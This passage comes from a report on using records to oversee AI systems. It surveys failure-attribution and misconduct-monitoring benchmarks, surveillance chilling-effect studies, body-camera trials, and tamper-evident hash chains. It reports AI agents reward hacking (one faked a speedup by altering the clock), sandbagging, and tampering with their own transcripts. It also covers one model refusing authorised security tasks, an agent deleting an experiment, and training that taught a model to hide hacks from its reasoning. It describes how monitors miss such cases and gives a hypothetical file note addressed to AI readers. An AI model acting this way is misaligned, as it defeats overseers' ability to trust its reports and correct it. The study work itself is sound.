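Older tests of lifelogs, which are archives of one person's daily life, mostly involved finding the wearable-camera picture that matched a written description. In many of these tests, outsiders supplied the labels. In *To Memories and Beyond* (2026), people instead annotated their own archives, which cover several years. The owner knows why they visited a building, but an overseer would nearly always be an outsider who could only guess.

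### Finding the step that caused a failure

The tests closest to incident investigation give an AI the log of a failed task and have it find where the task went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known set, Who&When. It has 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together.

For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correction, with later steps adjusted to follow from it, would have led to success. A log does not show what would have happened after a correction, so the experts had to work it out. They spent 84 hours on this, nearly half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

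The best AI methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and the models almost never found the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

In one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual cases. Such methods may therefore help an auditor find which part of a system fails most often, even if they are too unreliable to assign blame for a single failure, such as a deleted database.

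Some of the errors came from incomplete logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had received. They assembled logs of 220 failed runs that included the inputs, instructions and system settings. An AI that could navigate the log found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised the 30% to 33%.

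That is good experimental evidence for keeping fuller logs, and it supports the list of items Ezell and colleagues wanted investigators to have. Everything that improved the result was a record of the AI systems.

Later tests used longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, in which the original error typically came 48 steps before the end. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in real runs, judging each step by what the agent knew at the time. The researchers tested six leading models.

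| Source | Failed runs | Best accuracy on the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 14% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 220 | 33% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 24% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | 306 | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 541 | 32% |
| Rahman and colleagues, short science tasks | 38 | 63% |

The tests define the faulty step differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Requiring an exact match is also strict. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 22% of the time but came within three steps 49% of the time, and getting that close would save an investigator a lot of reading.

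Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger general models did. The low scores may therefore be partly due to a lack of good training examples, which a developer with many old incidents could supply.

Much higher scores have been reported, but some are misleading. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into each of many successful runs, so they knew exactly where the error was. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program on the words in these runs. The program processed each step separately, so it could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. On one agent system it still found the error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it 59% of the time.

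Inserting the error had left traces. In all but one of that system's 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. On another test, a similar program found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. An overseer who chose a program based on its scores on inserted errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would find natural ones.

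A failure may also have no single step that caused it. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions an earlier collection in which 148 transcripts contained 841 errors, nearly six each, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies that consider a single label often ill-posed. An index that attributed every incident to one step would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

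### Judging whether a transcript shows misconduct

An agent can fail honestly or succeed by cheating, so an overseer also needs to know whether it misbehaved. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts, to test this. People reviewed 2,690 of them. The two main kinds of misconduct are reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly).

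With a false-positive rate of 5%, the best AI monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation, but a company with a million transcripts a day would have too many to check at that rate.

The sandbagging figure comes mostly from staged examples. METR looked for sandbagging in its existing runs and found none, so it told a model to sandbag. It then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the chain of thought. The monitors were worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the chain of thought. Hiding it made little difference for reward hacking, because the cheating appeared in the agent's code.

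Monitors also missed obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster, and labelled the change a "performance trick" in the code. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that nobody had tampered with the timers.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, gave newer models a harder task. Their HackBench has 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. A typical transcript is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The monitor has to name the commands that are part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 65 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of named commands that were hacks, with recall, the share of the hacks that the monitor named.

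Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the score doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the 41 natural cases, so the test omits any natural hack the model overlooked. They inserted the hacks in the other 128 transcripts, so the concern about traces applies here too, although they updated the later output to match.

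Honest failures are a likely source of false accusations, because an agent that tries several odd approaches and gives up can look suspicious. The monitor in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) rated separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated its score, and only the second rating could raise an alarm. According to the paper's full title, a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing manipulation from honest failure.

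AI readers come close to human readers on some judgments. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared labels of deception in 48 logs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between the AI and people. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on 200 cases. The AI judges agreed well with the annotators on questions such as whether a coding agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking everything the agent did from start to finish.

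Judges may also believe an agent that falsely claims success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell customer-service agents' real successes from false ones. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65. Confident wording made the judges less likely to suspect failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded, and giving them the full task specification did not help. These judges are older than those in HackBench, but a monitor with this weakness would be easiest to fool when an agent confidently reports a false success.

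### What the UK AI Security Institute found in its transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. In each task, an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute usually reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, which was 55% for the newest model from each developer.

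Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and used GPT-4.1 to look for particular statements.

One model, which the institute calls B4, refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. Many of the transcripts of these attempts were about 800 messages long and consisted almost entirely of apologies. The model often entered its refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals counted as failures in its success score. Anyone who relied on the score could have concluded that B4 lacked a dangerous skill when it had not tried to use it.

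Other models gave up more politely, telling the user that the task was impossible or asking for help. One began its resignation message with "My dearest friend". Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to high. The institute would need new runs to find out how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems.

Rahman and colleagues found that runs scored as successes can also include harmful actions. An audit of their transcripts found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that counted as solved. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. About three-quarters of the actions were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them.

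### Questions that nobody thought to ask

The institute's staff searched for refusals because they had already seen some while reading. Retrieval works best for questions like this, where the investigator can describe what to look for. It returns passages that resemble the question, so it may never return a kind of misconduct that nobody has imagined. METR had the same difficulty when its first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts.

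Random sampling avoids this because it doesn't depend on a question. It is good at finding common behaviours that nobody expected, but nearly useless for rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of transcripts, the probability that a random sample of n contains no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. B4's refusals occur in 30% of transcripts, so a sample of ten would include at least one 97% of the time. A behaviour found in 1% of transcripts needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. One found in a single transcript per 100,000 needs about 300,000 for the same chance, which is too many for people to read.

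People can also use a sample to measure how much an AI reader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their results, and not just report it alongside them. If a monitor flags a share q of transcripts, the real share of misconduct is roughly:

(q − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

The reward-hacking monitor in MALT catches 87% of reward hacking with a 5% false-positive rate. If it flagged 9% of a company's transcripts, the real share containing reward hacking would be about 4.9%. This estimate corrects the total but doesn't show which transcripts the monitor got wrong, and it assumes that the company's cases are as easy to spot as METR's.

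Having a second model check the first can expose some errors. When Rahman and colleagues had two models classify mistakes, the models agreed fairly well on ten broad families but poorly on the detailed categories (a kappa of 0.30), so the researchers drew conclusions only from the broad families. Li and colleagues had two models from different companies check each inserted hack, and people settled the disagreements. This saves much human work, but no person reviews the cases where both models make the same mistake. Asking one model twice is an even weaker check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which judges gave the same answer more than 95% of the time when asked again but were still systematically biased.

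How a system reads the records also matters. *Agent System Operations* (2026) warns that language models tend to lose evidence in the middle of long logs. Statistical methods can flag suspicious sections but can't explain them, so one could use them to choose what a language model reads closely. The UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time, though it only spot-checked the answers. Scanning 90 transcripts for ten questions cost about £300, and the whole collection would cost about £21,000.

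Links back to the original entries are probably the easiest protection to provide. If the index records that an engineer left an agent's access on, a link to the ten seconds of audio lets the investigator hear the sentence and notice the word "until". HackBench similarly requires a monitor to give the number of each command it flags, so a person can look that command up. But a link can only expose a mistake in something the index mentions, so it would not help if the summary left the conversation out.

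### From benchmarks to billions of lives

These results apply most directly to AI logs. The transcripts in HackBench come from agents doing realistic work, and some are nearly four million characters long. But the tests usually present one transcript at a time, and no test described here measures the ability to follow projects across hundreds of agents, as investigators had to do in the Hugging Face case. Most of the transcripts came neither from agents that were trying to mislead an AI reader nor from attackers who had planted entries for it to find.

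The results are much weaker evidence about records of people. Humanity is awake for a combined total of about 131 billion hours a day, while EgoMonth has 300 hours of video. Each of its questions concerns one volunteer and has an answer somewhere in that volunteer's video. An overseer using the full record would first have to work out whose life to search, and would often be looking for something that never happened.

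Better models will raise the scores, perhaps quickly. But scoring these tests requires an answer key, which people made by reading transcripts or watching video. They could make one the same way for a sample of AI logs, but not for a question such as whether any AI system persuaded someone to commit a crime last year, because finding every case would mean checking everybody's life. If the index returned forty cases, the overseer would not know how many it had missed.

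## Studies of how people and AI systems behave when recorded

The tests of AI readers did not examine whether being recorded had changed the behavior in the transcripts and videos. People may act differently when they know they are being recorded, and so may AI systems. Overseers rely on warnings like the one that two OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face break-in. If recording everyone's conversations made such warnings rarer, the loss could outweigh the benefit of a searchable archive.

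### Deterrence, concealment and self-censorship

Suppose a company starts recording its engineers' meetings, and some of the engineers have been skipping a safety check when they are in a hurry. If they stop because of the recording, that is deterrence. If they keep skipping the check but arrange it on a walk outside to avoid being recorded, that is concealment. If a junior engineer suspects that the check doesn't work but keeps quiet to avoid being wrong on a recording, that is self-censorship, a chilling effect on speech.

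In all three cases, the recordings contain fewer mentions of trouble with the check. Managers who counted those mentions would conclude that safety had improved, but it improves only if the engineers stop skipping the check. To find out whether they have, the managers would need evidence from outside the meetings, such as the log of the check itself.

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* traces the theory to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who in 1978 described a chilling effect as an "act of deterrence" in which fear and uncertainty about the law put people off exercising their rights. On this view, the fear that stops the hurried engineers also silences the junior one, so an overseer can't easily have the first effect without some of the second. Schauer also thought the theory's assumptions were "most likely unprovable", because nobody can observe what people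 would otherwise have said. Researchers have since looked for events that let them estimate what people would have said.

### Wikipedia reading after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency (NSA), including its PRISM programme for collecting data from internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public learned of it only that month. Researchers could therefore treat the leak as a natural experiment and compare how people behaved before and after it.

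Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared Wikipedia traffic before and after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance. Penney chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views over the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

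A simple average can't separate a sudden shock from a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · (months since the start) + β₂ · (1 after the disclosures, otherwise 0) + β₃ · (months since the disclosures) + error

Y is the number of views in a month. β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when they came out, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. Fear of surveillance would make β₂ negative. If the fear lasted or grew, β₃ might be negative too.

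| | Sudden change | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 articles | Down 995,085 views, over 30% | No significant change |
| Without the article on Hamas | Down 693,617 views, just under 25% | From rising 41,421 a month to falling 26,092 |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down about 15% | Still rising |

Penney removed the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. But the evidence for a lasting decline is fragile because it depends on whether this one article is included.

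The fall across Wikipedia explains part of the drop. If the terrorism articles would have lost 15% of their views anyway, surveillance could account for only the remaining 10% or so. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. Penney's totals for all of Wikipedia covered every platform, so it isn't surprising that they kept rising while views of the terrorism articles fell. However, a gradual move to phones can't easily explain a sudden drop.

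The sharpest criticism came in a lawsuit that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. Penney gave evidence for Wikimedia, and the US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond, so each expert was working for one side. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views of the articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before PRISM became public. One possible reason for the peak is the Boston Marathon bombing that April. If curiosity about the bombing raised the trend line for the earlier months, the return to normal would look like a drop caused by fear of surveillance.

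Salzberg also objects to combining traffic from the 48 articles. Their traffic moved in different ways, and some of Penney's effects stopped being statistically significant when Salzberg treated the articles separately. In data running to 2018, Salzberg found no long-term decline, even after correcting for mobile views. But Salzberg did not offer a better model, and traffic could have recovered after a temporary chill in 2013.

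The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some readers stayed away for a while, but it doesn't reliably show how many did or for how long. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney's introduction to a later book, refers to tens of millions of people. Reaching that figure requires extrapolating well beyond the data, which count views rather than people and show fewer than three million views of the 48 articles in a typical month.

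Penney's survey of 415 internet users also suggests a modest effect. Respondents rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating was 2.62, slightly closer to unlikely than likely.

### Google searches after the same event

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied a wider range of topics, following 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list. Others were terms that volunteers thought would be embarrassing to be caught looking up. The rest were among the year's most popular searches and served as a rough control.

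The government's list includes words that few people would be afraid to type, such as "agriculture", so Marthews and Tucker asked nearly 6,000 people to each rate how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the disclosures, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%, though Penney, citing the same research, gives 5%. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and mostly outside the United States.

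This design is better than Penney's in one respect, because it compares risky and harmless searches in the same weeks. A general decline in Google use would not produce the pattern. But the data are an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can tell from them how many searches disappeared. The two studies are also not fully independent, because they share an event and much of a keyword list.

Neither study can rule out that people moved their searches elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Even that small share could matter, because the people who switched were presumably the most worried. If risky terms made up 1% of all searches, a 10% fall in them would amount to 0.1% of Google's traffic, and DuckDuckGo could have absorbed all of it. The number of people using Tor, a network that hides its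 users' locations, also rose fivefold that summer before falling back. Some of the people who seemed to be censoring themselves may therefore have been hiding their searches instead.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a later chapter, Marthews and Tucker argue that studies since 2013 show a chilling effect from mass surveillance, even though it is not aimed at anyone in particular. They discuss the objection that people might take more notice of a police car than of a distant computer, because a driver who sees a patrol car has a reason to think the police are interested in that driver. The distinction between targeted and mass surveillance would weaken with the full record, because an index would let someone search general recordings for one person in seconds.

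### The lasting effects of Stasi informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers who reported on their colleagues, neighbours and friends. Even so, it kept files on only a little over a third of the population, according to Marthews and Tucker.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares East German counties on either side of an administrative border. These counties were otherwise much alike, but the density of spies could differ because different Stasi offices were in charge. Simply comparing places that had many informers with places that had few would be unreliable, because the Stasi might have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented, and those places might have done badly after 1990 anyway. The paper combines the border comparison with an instrumental variable, which uses only the differences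 in spying that came from the Stasi's organisation and not from conditions in the county.

After reunification, people in places where there had been more spies still trusted one another and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016) found that they took part less in social activities and that more of them moved away.

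The effects of the Stasi's surveillance persisted after the Stasi had gone, which is the best evidence that surveillance can do lasting damage. Two differences make this evidence hard to apply to the record. First, the Stasi punished people for what its informers reported, so the effects include those of repression. Second, the informers were people their victims knew. Someone who learns that a friend was an informer has good reason to trust friends less, but might not react the same way to a log kept by software.

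Wearable recorders make the second difference less clear. A colleague who wears a microphone to get meeting notes also adds everyone else's remarks to the record. The colleague and the others in the room may not know who will search those remarks later.

### Warnings at work

Reading about terrorism is very different from reporting a fault in an AI system. An employee who reports a fault faces a much more concrete risk than a reader does, because the person who searches the record may also decide on promotions.

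A small drop in people's willingness to speak can matter when only a few of them know about a problem. Suppose three engineers notice that a safety test is broken, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it. The probability that none of them mentions it is 0.7³, or 34%. If recording cuts each engineer's chance of speaking by a tenth, to 27%, that probability rises to 39%. A cut of a tenth is about the size of the effect in the search study. If recording halves each engineer's chance, to 15%, the probability rises to 61%.

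There is little reason to expect the search study's average to hold for people with something at stake, such as an engineer who criticises a manager. Most people who looked up a risky term in 2013 had nothing to lose. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, in which 28% of the members who responded had censored themselves because of the surveillance disclosures. Worried writers may have been more likely to respond, so the true share was probably lower. Still, people whose work exposes them to trouble seem to react more strongly than the average web user.

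A recording can also help someone who reports a fault, by proving that a manager received the warning before the bad performance review. An engineer who has decided to make a formal complaint may therefore welcome being recorded, but one who only has a suspicion gains much less and still has to worry about sounding foolish. Prat's model of experts who give the safe answer fits this second engineer, as does the decline in dissent among newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee. Recording might thus lead people to make more documented complaints but voice fewer passing doubts. On balance, that could weaken AI oversight, because people often notice something odd long before they can show that it is dangerous.

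If an employee leaked information to a journalist, an employer with access to the index could list everyone who had ever spoken to that journalist. A legal ban on such searches would help only if employees believed the employer would obey it.

Psychologists studying monitoring at work have mostly measured output and stress. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but it slightly increased stress. In experiments by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek in 2024, people who thought AI was monitoring them felt less free to work in their own way, and resisted more, than people who thought a person was. They minded less if the AI was there to help them improve rather than to judge them. This suggests a company could reduce the harm by limiting what it uses recordings for, if its staff trust the limit.

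Chatbot logs raise the same problem for individual users. An employee who wonders whether a product breaks a safety law may well ask a chatbot before asking a person. But the employer may be able to read conversations on its company account, and the newer monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI send alerts about suspicious use to the customer, here the employer. The alerts are meant for misuse rather than awkward questions, but an employee who doesn't know what triggers them may still decide not to ask.

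In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), Penney and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that AI will make chilling effects much worse. Older surveillance needed human analysts to interpret what it collected, while AI can read everything and tailor its response to each person. They point to same-sex relationships, which became accepted partly because some people broke the rules long enough to change other people's minds. Similarly, whistleblowers may have to break a confidentiality agreement before anyone agrees that they were right to. The essay presents no new data, and Schneier and Penney say that nothing in history closely resembles what they describe, so their forecast is hard to check against past cases.

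### Police body-worn cameras

Oracle's Larry Ellison, quoted by Schneier and Penney, has predicted that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." Police forces have tested a version of this idea on their own officers in randomised trials, which can separate the effect of a camera from everything else that changes over time.

In an early trial in Rialto, California, researchers randomly chose the shifts on which police officers would wear cameras, and officers on those shifts used force about half as often. However, Rialto is a small town with a small police force, and there were few incidents.

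Washington, D.C. ran a much larger trial. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or work without one. They found only small differences in the use of force and in complaints from the public, and could not distinguish any of them from chance. The trial may have understated the effect, because officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wearing a camera transforms an officer's conduct.

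In 2020 Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of police body cameras for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found no consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints about officers fell by about 17%, but the review could not establish why. The cameras may have deterred officers from treating people badly, or deterred people from pursuing false complaints. They may also have led to self-censorship, with people deciding against making true complaints because there was footage of their own behaviour. The fall in complaints alone does not show which of these happened.

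The results seem to depend partly on who controls the recording. In a group of trials led by Barak Ariel, officers who followed the rule to record every encounter used force 37% less than those without cameras. Officers who chose when to switch the camera on used force 71% more. Compliance with the rule was not randomized, so the officers who ignored it may have differed in other ways. They may also have started recording only when an encounter was already turning violent. But officers who can switch off their cameras can easily conceal what they do, and Lum and colleagues also suggested that cameras may reduce force when officers have less discretion over when to record.

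It also matters who looks at the footage. An officer who considers hitting a suspect runs a risk of punishment of roughly:

P(recorded) · P(someone watches) · P(the department acts)

Suppose the camera is on 90% of the time, supervisors watch 5% of the footage, and the department acts on half the misconduct they see. The chance that the department acts on a given instance of misconduct is then 2.25%. Serious incidents usually attract more attention, but much routine rudeness probably attracts less. Now suppose AI reads all the footage and sends supervisors 80% of the recorded misconduct. With everything else unchanged, the chance rises to 36%, sixteen times as high.

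Most of the camera trials with disappointing results increased recording but barely changed people's capacity to review the recordings. An indexed record would mainly add that capacity, so these trials don't show that it would fail to deter people.

AI review would also add false accusations. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of harmless encounters, an officer who had twenty a day would come under suspicion about once a week. Officers might respond by avoiding encounters that could look bad, including some where people needed their help. Cautious engineers could similarly avoid difficult subjects. Better review may therefore strengthen both deterrence and self-censorship, and the balance would depend on how accurate the review was and how supervisors responded to alarms.

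### A penalty on what a model writes

Training can change an AI model's behaviour in ways that resemble the human reactions, even though the model doesn't fear for its career. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing a test and penalises it when its chain of thought mentions a forbidden shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so the model can learn to leave the shortcut out of its chain of thought without ever planning to deceive anyone.

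Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures on the run.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
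| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% by the end. If the signs of hacking correspond to 26% more hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled, with about 459 at the end for every 112 at the start.

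The words that a simple search would look for also declined faster than mentions of the hacks. At the end of the run, the model's reasoning still mentioned most hacks in some way, but it used far fewer of those words. A monitor that understood the reasoning would have done better than a keyword search, though it too would have missed the hacks that the reasoning didn't mention.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This is only one pair of runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

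Google could measure the concealment because the solutions themselves showed what the model had done, regardless of how it described its work. If an agent's shortcut left no trace outside its reasoning, the same training would hide the problem.

The model changed because of the penalty, not because Google kept a log, whereas people in the human studies changed their behaviour merely because they learned about the surveillance. A developer can therefore keep every transcript and still preserve its value, as long as the developer doesn't use the reasoning to train or select models.

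Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all the current models on a test of this ability, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. An overseer would want to measure this ability before trusting a model's chain of thought.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well whenever it has reason to believe overseers are watching, even if nobody has trained it on its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, some agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them.

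Developers usually encounter this as a problem with testing. They now commonly report in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety, that models sometimes recognise a test and mention it in their reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that deliberately underperformed in that assessment could seem less dangerous than it was.

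A model's recognising a test matters only if the model behaves well because of it. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is reassuring to the extent that the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

Counting the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a lower limit on how often it does, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a record of its behaviour would not provide.

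Overseers can also compare logs of an agent's ordinary activity with its test results. Suppose an agent cheats in one of every 500 ordinary runs but in none of 2,000 tests. If it were equally likely to cheat in both, the probability of seeing no cheating in the tests would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the tests resembled ordinary work, overseers would then have good reason to suspect that the agent could tell them apart. With only 200 tests, the probability would be 67%, so the absence of cheating would be weak evidence of this.

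This is an advantage of logging everything an AI system does, and it requires only the AI-log scope. It works best while models treat logged work as unobserved. If a model came to expect overseers to read every run, it might behave as carefully in ordinary use as it does in tests, which would be welcome as long as the logging was complete. The remaining danger would be an agent that found a way to act without being logged, as people do when they leave their phones behind.

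### Designs that can tell the reactions apart

Researchers can't tell whether recording deters misconduct or only causes it to be hidden unless they measure the misconduct in some other way. They also need to know what people would have said without being recorded to detect self-censorship.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Page views or searches before and after a disclosure | A fall in lawful activity on one service | Self-censorship from a move to another service |
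| Places with more and fewer informers | Lasting harm to trust and income | The effect of recording from that of repression |
| Random assignment of cameras | Deterrence, if the outcome is measured independently | Better conduct from fewer people complaining |
| Training with and without a penalty on reasoning | Concealment, if the results show the misconduct | A trained habit of silence from a plan to hide |
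| Tests compared with everyday logs | Behaviour that depends on recognising a test | Good conduct from misconduct outside both |

An AI company could run a more direct experiment by randomly choosing half its teams to have their meetings recorded and searched, then planting harmless faults in software that all the teams use, such as a safety test that always passes. The organisers would know how many faults there were, so they could measure what share each group reported, how quickly, and whether in a meeting or by private message. If recorded teams reported as many faults as the others, the case for the organisation scope would be stronger. If they reported fewer, the company would know roughly how many warnings it was losing by recording meetings.

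## Security research on false, missing and altered records

People and AI systems can try to hide misconduct by tampering with the record. In the Hugging Face case, agents put small falsified entries into their own transcripts. Computer scientists have good ways to detect changes to a stored entry, but much weaker protection against entries that were false from the start, events that nobody recorded, and text written to mislead an AI reader.

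### Four faults in one audit

Suppose the hospital's AI agent, which must never renew a prescription without a doctor's approval, renews a patient's blood thinner without one, and the patient has a serious bleed. An accurate log would show that the request arrived at 14:02, that the agent looked for an approval at 14:03 and found none, and that it renewed the prescription at 14:05. The table shows how each of the four faults would misdirect an audit.

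| Fault | What the record contains | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Nothing, because the renewal never reached the log | Every renewal in the log has an approval |
| False event | An approval by Dr Shah at 14:03, which the agent invented | Dr Shah made a mistake |
| Altered entry | "Approvals found: 1", which an administrator changed from 0 after the bleed | The agent followed the rule |
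| Misleading true entry | A note in the patient's file telling AI readers that a doctor has approved all renewals | The AI that reads the file reports no problem |

The note is a true entry in that somebody did put it in the file and the log records its words correctly. A human auditor would probably wonder why a medical note was addressed to AI readers, while an AI auditor might believe it or even treat it as an instruction.

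### Hashes and chains of hashes

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its entries detectable. It relies on a hash, a short number that a fixed calculation produces from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the data almost always gives a different one.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each entry is a number made up of its time and, for the search, the number of approvals found. The entry's hash is the remainder when this number, with the previous entry's hash written on the end, is divided by 97.

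| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Joined together | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02, request arrives | 1402 | 00 | 140200 | 35 |
| 14:03, agent finds 0 approvals | 14030 | 35 | 1403035 | 27 |
| 14:05, agent renews | 1405 | 27 | 140527 | 71 |

If the administrator changes the 0 to a 1, the middle entry becomes 1403135 and its hash becomes 30. The renewal entry still contains 27, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the chain is broken.

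Because there are only 97 possible hashes, the administrator could easily find a different false entry that also hashes to 27. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes and is designed to make finding two inputs with the same hash infeasible.

But an administrator who controls the whole log can also change the 27 in the renewal entry to 30. That entry's hash then becomes 74, and the log is consistent again. In a longer log, software could update all the later entries to match in moments. The chain exposes the change only if somebody outside the hospital already holds the original final hash, 71. A regulator who receives the final hash every evening can later detect a change to any entry from that day or before, without seeing any patient's data.

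### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

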